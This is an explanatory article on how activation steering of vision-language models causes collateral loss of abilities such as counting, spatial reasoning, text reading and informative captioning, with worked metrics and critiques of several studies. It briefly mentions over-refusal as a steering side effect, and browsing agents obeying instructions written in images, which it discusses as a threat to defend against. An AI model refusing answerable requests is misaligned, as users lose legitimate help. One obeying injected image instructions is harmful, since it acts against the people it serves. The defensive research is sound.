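# Measuring capability loss caused by steering multimodal models

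## What steering does to a multimodal model and what counts as a loss

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves by altering its activations, the numbers passing through it, at a chosen point while it runs. The weights stay the same, so switching the intervention off restores the original model exactly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) places steering alongside two older ways of adapting a language model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input.

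Most steering research has dealt with models that handle only text. Researchers now also steer vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also receive images, to make them invent fewer objects when they describe a picture, refuse harmful requests or adopt a certain tone. But a model uses the same activations for everything it does. Ostermann and colleagues put entangled representations first on their list of open problems, because several concepts overlap in the same activations and changing one can change others. They use "specificity" to mean that an adaptation changes its target and little else. Steering a VLM could affect many other abilities, since the model uses one network to count, read street signs, judge where objects are relative to each other and write coherent sentences.

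### From picture to answer

Most VLMs follow the three-part design described in *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and produces one vector per patch. A projector, usually a small network, maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for words, producing image tokens. The language model then receives the image tokens and text tokens (the pieces of the user's question) as one sequence.

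The language model is a stack of layers, typically about thirty in the smaller models that researchers steer. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A mechanism called attention carries information between positions, which is how the content of a patch reaches the word that the model is about to produce. After the last layer L, the model turns the vector at the current position t into probabilities for the next token:

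p(next token) = softmax(W h_t^(L))

Here W is a fixed matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model first processes the image and the question together (the prompt pass), then generates its answer one token at a time.

A model can answer a question about an image incorrectly even when its internal representation still contains the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the final-layer image tokens of three unsteered VLMs, then gave the models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models answered almost none of the leg questions correctly, yet human annotators found the wrong leg count preserved in 93.4 to 97.8 per cent of the reconstructed images. A drop in accuracy after steering could likewise mean that the model lost the visual information or that it failed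 to use it, and the accuracy score alone is not enough to determine which.

### Adding, removing and gating

Write h for the activation vector at some layer and position, v for a steering vector (a direction in the same space) and α for the steering strength. The commonest operation is addition:

h′ = h + αv

At α = 0 nothing happens, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. To find v, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a standard method called contrastive activation addition. It takes N prompts, each with one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for the two answers, and averages the differences:

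v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Other methods take v from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, each with its own direction. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a "red" direction from an SAE for a text-only model. They added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B, a VLM that Google built on that text model, as it processed a plain yellow-orange picture. The model's probability for "orange" peaked at a strength of 50, and "red" was the most likely answer beyond 75. Colour was the target here, but the same shift would have been damage if the target had been something else.

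Raw values of α are hard to compare across models because activation sizes differ. For vectors of unit length, Gan and colleagues searched strengths from 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but from 0.2 to 1.2 in another VLM, Idefics3, whose activations are much smaller. Raj therefore also reports the size of the push as a fraction of the typical activation size. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, scale the push by the size of the activation in the formula h′ = h + α‖h‖v, where v has unit length, so α = 0.12 always means a push 12 per cent as long as the activation.

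The second operation projects a direction out. For a direction u of length one,

h′ = h − (uᵀh)u

where uᵀh is a single number, the extent of h along u. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). An activation with nothing along u passes through unchanged, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount whether or not the concept is present. Removal still destroys anything else that the model happened to store along u. Li and colleagues use a variant that takes the component out and puts a constant c in its place, h′ = h − (uᵀh)u + cu, with one value of c for following the image and another for following general knowledge.

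The third operation scales the effect by a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that depends on the input:

h′ = h + λ g(h) v

In *SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), λ sets the steering strength, a small trained network proposes the change, and a second network computes a separate gate value for each dimension of the activation. A gate should protect unrelated requests, but only if it stays closed for them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a case where this failed in a text-only model with 70 billion parameters. Neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of the boundary that triggers honesty steering, so the method also steered harmless inputs, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, dropped by 16 points. Another method in the same experiments stayed within about 3 points of the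 unsteered model.

### Why the place matters

All three operations work on any vector, so they can be applied almost anywhere in a VLM. Inside the vision encoder, they change the image's representation before it reaches the language model. This can affect every visual ability, but it doesn't affect requests without an image. In the standard design, the encoder doesn't receive the user's question, so a gate placed there can respond to the image but not to the question.

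An engineer can steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both. Steering text tokens leaves the image vectors unchanged at the steered layer but changes how the model processes the question, so it can also harm text-only conversations. Gan and colleagues compared the options on 150 questions about spatial relations. With an averaged-difference vector, PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy rose from 76.0 per cent to 83.3 with text tokens steered, 78.7 with image tokens steered and 81.3 with both. The gap between steering image tokens and steering both is four answers. The larger PaliGemma2-10B gained 4.0 points from steering text tokens and lost 0.7 points, or one answer, from steering image tokens.

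When steering is applied also matters. Gan and colleagues never steer the answer tokens. *Through the LENS* (2026) also changes activations only while the model processes the prompt, at visual positions, textual positions or both. The changes still affect the answer because generated tokens attend to the altered positions, but the new tokens are not steered directly. Wang and colleagues steer the end of the prompt and then every generated token. In a long answer, the steering is applied again at each step, and any odd word becomes input for the next one. This method would probably harm fluency most, and a test with one-word answers would miss that harm.

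The effect of steering also depends on the layer where it is applied. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni, a 28-layer model that takes text, audio and images, towards joyful language. Steering at the last layer raised a classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as a random push. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. They highlight a 26-fold gap, but that compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The gap between layer 18 and the last layer is about sevenfold. The choice of layer matters for side effects because steering at a poor layer takes more strength to get the same result, and more strength usually harms other capabilities more.

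### Collateral loss

Collateral loss is the unsteered score minus the steered score, on the same items, for an ability that was not the target:

loss = score(unsteered) − score(steered)

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines side effects this way for text-only models. It flips any metric where lower is better, so a positive number always means damage.

Suppose a VLM is steered toward a politer tone, and the ability at risk is reading text in photographs. On 200 questions, the unsteered model gets 150 right (75 per cent) and the steered one gets 138 right (69 per cent). The loss is 6 percentage points, or 8 per cent of the original score. An abstract that reports "an 8% drop" may mean a loss of 8 percentage points or a loss of 8 per cent relative to the original score. The net loss of 12 correct answers might come from 28 changes, with 20 answers going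 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Only a comparison on the same questions can show these changes. If the steered model were tested on a different set of 200 questions, part of the 6-point loss could come from harder questions.

A capability loss can be negative, meaning that steering improved the capability. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved capabilities it did not target, and that reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the gain.

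Damage comes in four kinds, and a test for one can miss the others entirely.

Task accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, is the most familiar measure. It is specific to the task, so a result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three text benchmarks within 3 points, then tried the same settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the choice. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, although with only 64 problems per run, most of the individual drops were within the noise.

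Informativeness is how much of the image's content an answer mentions. A steered model that names four objects in a kitchen, where it named eight before steering, is less informative but may have made no errors. Researchers measure informativeness by object recall or coverage, and accuracy on yes/no questions does not measure it.

Fluency is whether the text still reads as competent language. The two usual measures, perplexity and a fluency score from a language model, can disagree. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, roughly as the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. In the joy experiment of Wang and colleagues, perplexity rose by about half, from 5.62 to 8.39, while the fluency score for the steered answers changed by only 0.03. Wang and colleagues conclude that basic abilities survived, also citing GSM8K accuracy of 16 per cent before steering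 and 18 per cent after. However, a model that starts at 16 per cent has little room to fall, and both capability tests use only text, so neither could have detected damage to vision or hearing.

The last kind is changed behaviour on unrelated requests, which can happen without any loss of ability. One example is over-refusal, where the model declines a request it should have answered. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour shifts others, across 67 behaviours in three language models, and found that these shifts were widespread. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of them, so checking that two vectors point in different directions is weak protection against these shifts.

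### Three comparisons

Loss is defined relative to the unsteered model, so that model is the first comparison. This comparison alone doesn't show why the score fell. Any large enough disturbance will harm a network, so the second comparison is a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention at the same place with a random vector of equal size. If the random vector brings the photograph reader down to 146 right answers, a loss of 2 points, then 4 of the original 6 points lost are beyond what a random disturbance of that size caused.

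Li and colleagues used such a control. Their test counts an item as correct only if the model gives the picture's answer when it should follow the picture and the common-knowledge answer when it should ignore it. Averaged over six VLMs, the unsteered models scored 14.7 per cent with explicit instructions. Without instructions, the models scored 37.7 per cent when steered with the learned direction and 5.9 per cent with a random one. The learned direction clearly encodes something specific. The fall from 14.7 to 5.9 suggests that disturbing those layers does harm by itself, though the missing instructions may account for some of it.

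The label "random" needs checking because it can mean pure noise or, as in Yang and colleagues, a vector computed from the real training examples after shuffling their labels. These are different tests. Raj ran both, and neither kind of vector moved the target behaviour much. But those comparisons measure the intended effect. Explaining a capability loss requires running the capability tests with the random vectors too.

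The third comparison is with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour. If writing "please be polite" gives the same tone and leaves 148 answers right, 5 points of the loss from steering were avoidable. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two text-only models, and no activation steering method achieved a stronger target effect than a well-written prompt without larger combined side effects. Prompts may be a weaker alternative in VLMs. Gan and colleagues tried 30 prompts for spatial questions, and even the best lowered PaliGemma2-3B's score from 76.0 to 74.0. The comparison is fair only when the prompt and the steering vector have an equal target effect. Finding that point requires a trade-off curve, which plots effect against loss as the steering strength varies.

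### The recurring benchmarks

Studies in this area often use the same ten image benchmarks. Most score a letter, a yes or no, or a short phrase, so they cannot measure damage to fluency or informativeness. CHAIR, MM-Vet and one half of AMBER score longer text.

- POPE asks yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the image, with half the correct answers "yes", so that a model guessing blindly scores about 50 per cent.
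- CHAIR counts the objects in a caption that are not in the image, as a share of all objects mentioned and as a share of captions with at least one.
- AMBER scores free descriptions for invented objects and for coverage of the real ones, and adds yes/no questions on objects, attributes and relations.
- MME puts yes/no questions on 14 subtasks, from counting and position to translation and simple code, and reports points instead of a percentage.
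- MM-Vet has 218 open questions that combine abilities such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, with a language model as grader.
- MMStar consists of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that its makers selected because answering them requires the image.
- MMMU sets college-level exam questions with diagrams, charts and photographs across 30 subjects.
- RealWorldQA asks short questions about everyday scenes, many of them photographed from vehicles, with an emphasis on spatial understanding.
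- TextVQA asks about photographs where the answer depends on text in the scene, such as a shop sign or a label.
- OCRBench tests reading more broadly, with 1,000 questions that range from single words to documents and handwritten formulas.

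## Removing the ability to read text in images: effects on counting, spatial reasoning and visual questions

Text in an image can mislead a model that reads it. If someone writes "goose" across a picture of a cat, a vision model may classify the cat as a goose. A browsing agent may also follow instructions written in an image on a web page. One possible defence is to switch off text reading while the model runs. This is also a demanding test of collateral loss, because it should remove one visual ability without affecting the others.

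In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) built a switch to turn off the ability to read text in images in five VLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then measured its effects on counting, spatial reasoning and general visual questions.

### Finding the text directions

Steinberg and Gal took 315 photographs containing signs, labels or screens from a collection called EgoTextVQA. For each one they made a copy in which an image-editing model had painted over the text. They ran both versions through the VLM and subtracted the activations at every layer:

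Δh = h(original) − h(text painted out)

Principal component analysis gives the directions along which these differences vary most, in order of size. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction alone accounts for 72.9 per cent of the variance. To steer the model, they projected out the top N directions, which extends the removal formula from one direction to several:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (pcᵢᵀh) pcᵢ, for i = 1 to N

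They did this at every image and text position, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. They kept the strength at full removal and varied only the layers and N.

Painting over part of an image leaves traces, and the directions might encode those traces instead of the text. To check, Steinberg and Gal painted over the same number of boxes, matched in size, where there was no text. Directions from these boxes lowered text reading by only 0.1 points, compared with 69.6 points for the text directions, so the text directions do concern text. The box directions would also have been a good control for collateral loss, but Steinberg and Gal report no counting or spatial scores for them.

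### What the five models lost

Steinberg and Gal used CountBench for counting, EmbSpatial for spatial reasoning and RealWorldQA for general visual questions. The table gives the percentage scores before and after steering, at the setting the paper highlights for each model.

| Model | Layers | Directions removed | CountBench | EmbSpatial | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
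| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Switching off text reading in Qwen3-VL-4B seems to do almost no harm to its other abilities. Its text reading score fell by 56.2 points and its spatial reasoning score by 2, while the other two scores rose. In the other four models, RealWorldQA scores fell by 6 to 22 points. InternVL's scores fell on every test, including by 44 points on spatial questions.

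Steinberg and Gal write that the 8B model replicates the 4B pattern. That holds for counting and roughly for spatial reasoning, but not for RealWorldQA, where the 4B model gained 1 point and the 8B model lost 14. The two models may also have lost different amounts of reading ability. The appendix lists 74.4 for the 8B model beside an unsteered reading score of 92.0, but it is unclear whether 74.4 is the remaining accuracy or the drop. It is probably the drop, because removal at layer 17 alone left accuracy at only 42.3 per cent. If so, the 8B model lost more reading ability than the 4B model, which may explain part of the extra damage to its other abilities.

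Some of the RealWorldQA loss may be the intended effect. Many of the pictures show streets, and any question that depends on a road sign also tests reading.

### How one layer changes the verdict

The paper reports more settings for Qwen3-VL-4B than for any other model. The next table shows six of them, with changes in points. Where the CountBench column has two figures, two tables in the paper give different results for the same setting.

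| Layers | Directions removed | Text reading | CountBench | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 | −53.6 | +4.8 / +5.3 | −1 |
| 18 | 5 | −72.7 | +0.5 | −13 |
| 19 | 5 | −27.3 | +4.8 / +0.2 | −3 |
| 16–20 | 1 | −86.1 | −1.7 / −2.2 | −10 |
| 16–20 | 3 | −76.3 | +6.9 | −2 |
| 17–19 | 5 | −56.2 | +4.3 | +1 |

Moving the intervention from layer 17 to layer 18 raises the RealWorldQA loss from 1 point to 13. Someone who tested only layer 18 would have concluded that reading can't be separated from general vision in this model. Intervening at layer 18 also removes more of the reading ability, which could explain part of the difference. But removing three directions at layers 16 to 20 suppresses reading even more and lowers the RealWorldQA score by only 2 points.

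Steinberg and Gal suggest that layer 18 holds information used for both reading and general visual reasoning. Their best setting is hard to reconcile with this, because it raises the RealWorldQA score even though it removes five directions at layer 18, as the harmful setting does, and five more at each neighbouring layer. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since changing layer 17 alters what reaches layer 18. But an error in either measurement could also explain the difference.

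Architecture may matter too. Qwen3-VL feeds image features from several depths of its vision encoder into the first layers of the language model (a design called DeepStack), while Phi-4 and InternVL take in all image features at the input. Removal hurts reading most around the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B but near the start of Phi-4 and InternVL. Steinberg and Gal conclude that InternVL's design ties reading to vision in general. When they removed five directions at layer 2, InternVL scored 4.0 per cent on EmbSpatial and 6.0 per cent on RealWorldQA, which suggests that it had largely stopped giving usable answers.

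One row in the paper's appendix suggests otherwise. Removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 of InternVL lowered text reading by 73.2 points, nearly as much as the strongest early-layer setting. Counting fell by 0.5 points and spatial reasoning by 3.7, while RealWorldQA rose by 1. The paper treats these layers as a control and barely discusses the row. If the figure is right, InternVL can also lose most of its ability to read text with little damage to other abilities, and the collapse comes more from steering at layer 2 than from the architecture. Testing the text directions at layer 2 of a Qwen model would help settle this, but the paper reports effects on Qwen's other abilities only from layer 12 onwards.

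The best layer for removing text also depends on the kind of text. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the directions from street and household scenes hurt reading most at layer 18. On OCRBench they hurt it most at layer 30, and on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, at layer 4. An engineer therefore can't use the losses measured around layer 17 to estimate the losses from blocking text in documents.

### Does reading get in the way of counting?

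Counting improved in four of the five models. Steinberg and Gal propose that reading and counting compete for room in the activations, so removing reading helps counting. If so, removing more of the reading should generally help counting more. The paper's fullest list, which covers 14 settings for Qwen3-VL-4B, doesn't show this pattern. The setting that suppressed reading most, by 86.1 points, lowered counting by 2.2 points, while the one that suppressed it least, by 13.4 points, raised counting by 4.8. Across all 14 settings, the correlation between the loss in reading and the gain in counting is about −0.2. Extending the best setting from layers 17–19 to 17–20 removed more reading but turned a 4.3-point gain in counting into an 18.5-point loss.

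A separate experiment on attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer's attention mechanism, gives the idea better support. Steinberg and Gal ranked the 720 heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by how strongly they attend to text compared with background, then set the output of the top 93 to zero. Reading fell by 8.2 points and counting rose by 5.0. When they switched off 93 random heads instead, repeating the draw ten times, counting fell by 6.8 points on average, with a spread of 2.1, and reading fell by 2.1.

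The text heads cluster in layers 17 to 24, however, and the paper describes the control heads only as randomly selected. If many of them came from early layers, where the model is still taking in the image, their location could explain the damage. The projection experiments, which produce the main results, have no random control for collateral loss. An obvious control would be to remove five random directions at layers 17 to 19 and rerun the three benchmarks.

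The scoring rule could also explain the gains. A reply passes if it contains the correct answer or if the correct answer contains it, so "1" would pass when the correct answer is "10", and a reply that mentions several numbers has more chances to match. Steering could therefore change the score by changing the form of the replies, without changing how well the model counts. On a subset of answers, a VLM judge agreed with the automatic marks 97 per cent of the time, but a 3 per cent disagreement is not much smaller than the gains.

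A simpler test of whether reading interferes with counting is to paint the text out of the counting images and leave the model unsteered. If reading does interfere, the model should count better on the edited images but show no gain on images that never had text.

### Choosing the best setting on the test scores

The paper's main table for Qwen3-VL-4B covers 12 settings. Steinberg and Gal label one of them "Best" using the same benchmark scores they report as its result, which favours a setting that scored well by chance. The chosen setting is the only one of the 12 that beat the unsteered model on RealWorldQA. On average, the 12 settings scored 3.75 points below the unsteered model on RealWorldQA and 1.6 points below it on EmbSpatial. Counting rose by an average of 2.4 points in this table but fell by 0.5 in the longer list of 14 settings.

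The 8B model offers a fairer test because it was given the setting that had looked best in the 4B model. With that setting, counting scores again rose, by 2.9 points, but RealWorldQA scores did not. All three settings reported for the 8B model raised counting by 2.9 to 4.4 points and lowered RealWorldQA by 12 to 16. The counting effect may well be real, but only one setting in one model supports the claim that the ability to read can be removed without lowering scores on general visual questions.

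In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used separate datasets to choose which attention heads to switch off in CLIP and to test the result. CLIP matches images with captions, and its image half serves as the vision encoder in many VLMs. The researchers ranked its heads by how much they attend to text and switched them off one at a time, keeping a head off only if this helped the model resist misleading text. They stopped once accuracy on a training set of ordinary images had dropped by 1 point. On the test datasets, accuracy on images with misleading text rose by up to 31 points. On ordinary images, nearly all changes stayed within 1 point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on aircraft types. A loss slightly above the 1-point limit is to be expected on new data, since the limit was applied only to the training set.

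Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, add a gate. They first record how large each text head's output usually is on images without text, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. On a new image, they suppress the head only if its output φ is unusually large:

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Constant suppression reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1 per cent, while the reported loss with the gate was near zero. Both CLIP studies measure this loss with image classification, which assigns one label per picture and is a poor test of counting or position. The gate also can't distinguish a misleading label from a shop sign that the user wants to read, since both activate the text heads.

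### How many questions were there?

Steinberg and Gal state that all their evaluations used complete datasets, but their RealWorldQA scores would fit smaller samples. The released dataset has more than 700 questions, so one answer should change the score by less than 0.15 points, and scores such as 75.3 should be common. Every reported score is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit about 200 questions. The 4B model's scores are all whole numbers, which would fit 100 questions, and the 8B model's scores are all even numbers, which would fit 50.

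With 200 questions, the rise from 75.0 to 76.0 per cent is two more correct answers. The margin of error for a score near 75 per cent is about 6 points either way, so a gain of 1 point or a loss of 2 could be chance. The 13-point loss at layer 18 is larger than this margin. If the 8B model answered only 50 questions, its 14-point loss is a net loss of seven correct answers.

EmbSpatial has a related problem. The unsteered scores for Phi-4 and InternVL, 62.2 and 69.2, are not multiples of 0.5, while all their steered scores are. The steered and unsteered models may therefore have answered different questions, in which case the difference in scores is not strictly a collateral loss. That would hardly explain InternVL's 44-point drop, but it could matter for smaller changes.

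The CountBench figures are also in doubt because two tables disagree. For three directions at layers 17 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one table implies a gain of 2.1 points and the other reports a loss of 3.5. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same setting should give the same score. The 5.6-point gap is larger than the 4.3-point gain that the paper highlights.

### A loss that visual benchmarks would miss

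CountBench, EmbSpatial and RealWorldQA all show the model an image and ask for a short answer. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found damage that such tests could not detect. To find the heads that a VLM uses to transcribe a page, they checked whether each head attends to the exact patch showing the word that the model is producing. They also looked for the heads that copy a sentence out of a long passage of plain text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads were the same for both tasks, depending on whether the page contained running text, tables or formulas.

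Switching off the 20 strongest transcription heads cut the model's recall on the text-only copying task from 0.906 to between 0.25 and 0.40, so the model lost much of its ability to quote from text it received as text. On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, switching off the shared heads did not harm performance significantly more than switching off random heads from the same layers, so testing only on POPE would have missed the loss in copying ability.

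Huangfu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the models that Steinberg and Gal steered. Removing 20 heads left text-only copying intact. Removing 27 cut recall from 1.0 to 0.41 for table heads and 0.34 for formula heads, but only to 0.97 for running-text heads. Steinberg and Gal project out directions instead of switching off heads, so their method may not cause the same loss. But it plausibly could, because they apply the projection to text positions as well as image positions. A test of copying from a pasted document would be easy to add.

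Earlier results on larger models are more reassuring. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) masked the 20 strongest text-reading heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. The score on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, fell from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads gave 75.1. Masking the text-reading heads lowered scores on two text-only question sets by 1.2 and 2.1 points. In InternVL2-8B, DocVQA fell from 39.1 to 24.2, and the text-only scores fell by 1.7 and 1.0 points. Baek and colleagues conclude that reading heads and copying heads are largely distinct.

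The two studies differ in model size, in how they identify the heads and in what they test. Damage to a copying mechanism impairs exact reproduction of a sentence more than it impairs answering a question about a passage, so the question sets may have missed part of the loss. Both studies also found that damage can appear suddenly. In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking 5 or 10 reading heads hurt DocVQA performance little more than masking random ones, and performance fell sharply only when 20 were masked. Finding little damage at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a slightly stronger intervention would also do little damage.

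### Text reading when the target is something else

Few studies that steer a VLM for another purpose report how the steering affects its ability to read text. *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its method, AOD, steers models away from inventing objects. AOD learns a direction that separates right from wrong answers on POPE, then computes the next-token scores twice, once with the activation's component along that direction reduced and once with it increased. The final scores favour tokens that score higher when the component is reduced. The table gives results on OCRBench-v2, a successor to OCRBench, for AOD and two earlier steering methods for reducing hallucination, ASD and TruthPrInt.

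| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 16.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| ASD | 23.6 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| TruthPrInt | 25.1 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| AOD | 27.2 | 52.4 | 54.4 |

Reading improved in every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to less reliance on what usually appears in text and more on the image. That is plausible for reading, since a model that guesses the likely word will often be wrong. Still, 10.4 points on a base of 16.8 is a large gain for a direction learned from yes/no questions about objects, and the main comparison doesn't include a random direction. The table also shows each method at only one setting. On POPE, AOD's performance collapsed when steering was too strong, and reading might start to suffer at a lower or higher strength.

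The same method can raise a model's score on one text-reading benchmark and lower it on another. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) changes a model's output probabilities, rather than its activations, by comparing its predictions for a clear and a noisy image. Cheng and colleagues found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's OCRBench-v2 score by 2.6 points. In *MINT* (2025), it lowered the same model's score on the OCR part of MME from 145 to 110 out of 200, but raised MiniGPT-4's from 85 to 115. That part of MME has only 40 questions and gives extra credit when a model answers both questions about an image correctly, so a change in about five answers can move the score by 35 points.

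A model's total benchmark score can rise even when it gets worse at reading text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Internal Fact-based Contrastive Decoding* (2025) applies another decoding method to InstructBLIP. The total over ten MME perception tasks rose from 1,037 to 1,145, while the OCR score fell from 95 to 80. With a competing decoding method, the OCR score fell to 70 and the total still rose.

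Steering studies often leave out OCR tasks. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports four of the 14 MME tasks (existence, count, position and colour) and total scores for MM-Vet, which includes reading questions. Its method raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet total from 38.9 to 39.3, while ICT, an earlier steering method against hallucination, lowered it to 33.4. The total doesn't show whether the reading questions account for any of ICT's 5.5-point loss, which is a reason to look at them separately.

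## Steering against hallucination: fewer errors or fewer statements

A VLM hallucinates when it describes something that the image doesn't show, such as a truck on an empty street. Many steering methods try to prevent this, and their developers usually report large gains. But a model can make fewer errors either by getting better at recognising what is in the image or by saying less about it, which makes its descriptions less informative.

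### Counting invented and missing objects

CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled the objects. The model describes each photograph, and a program compares the objects it mentions with the labels. This gives two error rates:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

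Object recall, computed from the same captions, measures informativeness:

recall = real objects mentioned / real objects in the image

Suppose a photograph shows eight labelled objects: a person, a dog, a bench, a bus, a car, a traffic light, a bicycle and a backpack. The unsteered model writes, "A person walks a dog past a bench. A bus, a car and a truck wait at a traffic light, and a cat looks on." Two of the eight objects it names, the truck and the cat, are not in the photograph, so CHAIR-I is 25 per cent. It names six of the eight labelled objects, so recall is 75 per cent.

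After steering, the model's caption is "A person walks a dog while a bus waits." CHAIR-I falls to 0, a perfect score, and the caption no longer counts against CHAIR-S. The new caption leaves out the two errors but also three true statements, so recall falls to 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Steering may not have improved the model's ability to recognise what is in the image.

Published averages allow a rough estimate of the same trade. If a model names each object once, then for every 100 real objects in the pictures, the number it invents is about

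recall × CHAIR-I / (1 − CHAIR-I)

with recall in per cent. For the unsteered caption above, this gives 75 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 25 invented objects per 100 real ones, which matches two in eight. Long captions often name an object twice, so the estimate is only approximate.

CHAIR recognises only COCO's 80 object categories, so mentioning a chandelier doesn't affect the score, whether or not the image contains one. Colours, positions and written text don't count either, and neither half of the score measures whether a reader would consider the caption good.

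AMBER works similarly on 1,004 images with more detailed object lists. Its Hal score is the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination, and its Cover score corresponds to recall.

### Six methods on three models

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared six methods for reducing hallucination on both halves of these scores, using three VLMs with 7 billion parameters each (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP). They hypothesize that the methods lower error rates by making the models commit to less, which they call risk suppression.

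Only two of the six methods, CEI and AFTER, edit hidden states. VCD and M3ID change the output probabilities, while AGLA and CAAC work on the model's attention to the image. Results for the last four show how the benchmarks behave but are not direct evidence about activation steering.

CEI comes from Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*. It saves the final-layer activation c at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. At each later step it blends c into the activation at layer 10:

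h′ = (1 − α)h + αc

The idea is that c still reflects the image closely, while the model's own computation reflects it less as the text gets longer. In the dynamic version, α rises when the model's next-word prediction seems uncertain. In the formula, a larger share of c leaves a smaller share of the model's current computation, which may be a drawback.

*AFTER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns COCO's labels into a written description of each image. It runs the model once on the description and a question, and once on the image and the same question. The steering vector is the average difference in the attention heads' outputs between the two runs. A small trained network then adjusts the vector to each new question.

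The table shows Fazli and colleagues' measurements of the two steering methods on 500 COCO images. The last two columns are calculated from the estimate above, so they are in objects per 100 real objects in the pictures.

| Model | Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Invented objects avoided | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CEI | 46.6 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 9.5 | 79.6 → 68.6 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
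| LLaVA-1.5 | AFTER | 46.6 → 39.6 | 14.8 → 10.5 | 79.6 → 76.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| InstructBLIP | CEI | 50.8 → 30.4 | 15.9 → 8.0 | 75.7 → 69.2 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| InstructBLIP | AFTER | 50.8 → 30.6 | 15.9 → 7.6 | 75.7 → 69.4 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CEI | 33.0 → 30.6 | 9.1 → 9.8 | 64.7 → 64.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | AFTER | 33.0 → 25.8 | 9.1 → 9.3 | 64.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

CEI cuts LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by a third, but the model also stops mentioning about eleven real objects for every seven hallucinated ones it avoids. On InstructBLIP, both methods remove somewhat more hallucinated objects than real ones. Whether fewer hallucinations justify the omissions depends on the use. A doctor might accept the omissions in a description of a scan, while a blind user who wants to know what is in a room might not.

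On LLaVA-NeXT, however, AFTER reduces the share of captions with an error (CHAIR-S) but slightly raises the share of mentioned objects that are invented (CHAIR-I). The model probably invents about as many objects as before, but in fewer captions, so CHAIR-S alone would have shown an improvement that CHAIR-I does not.

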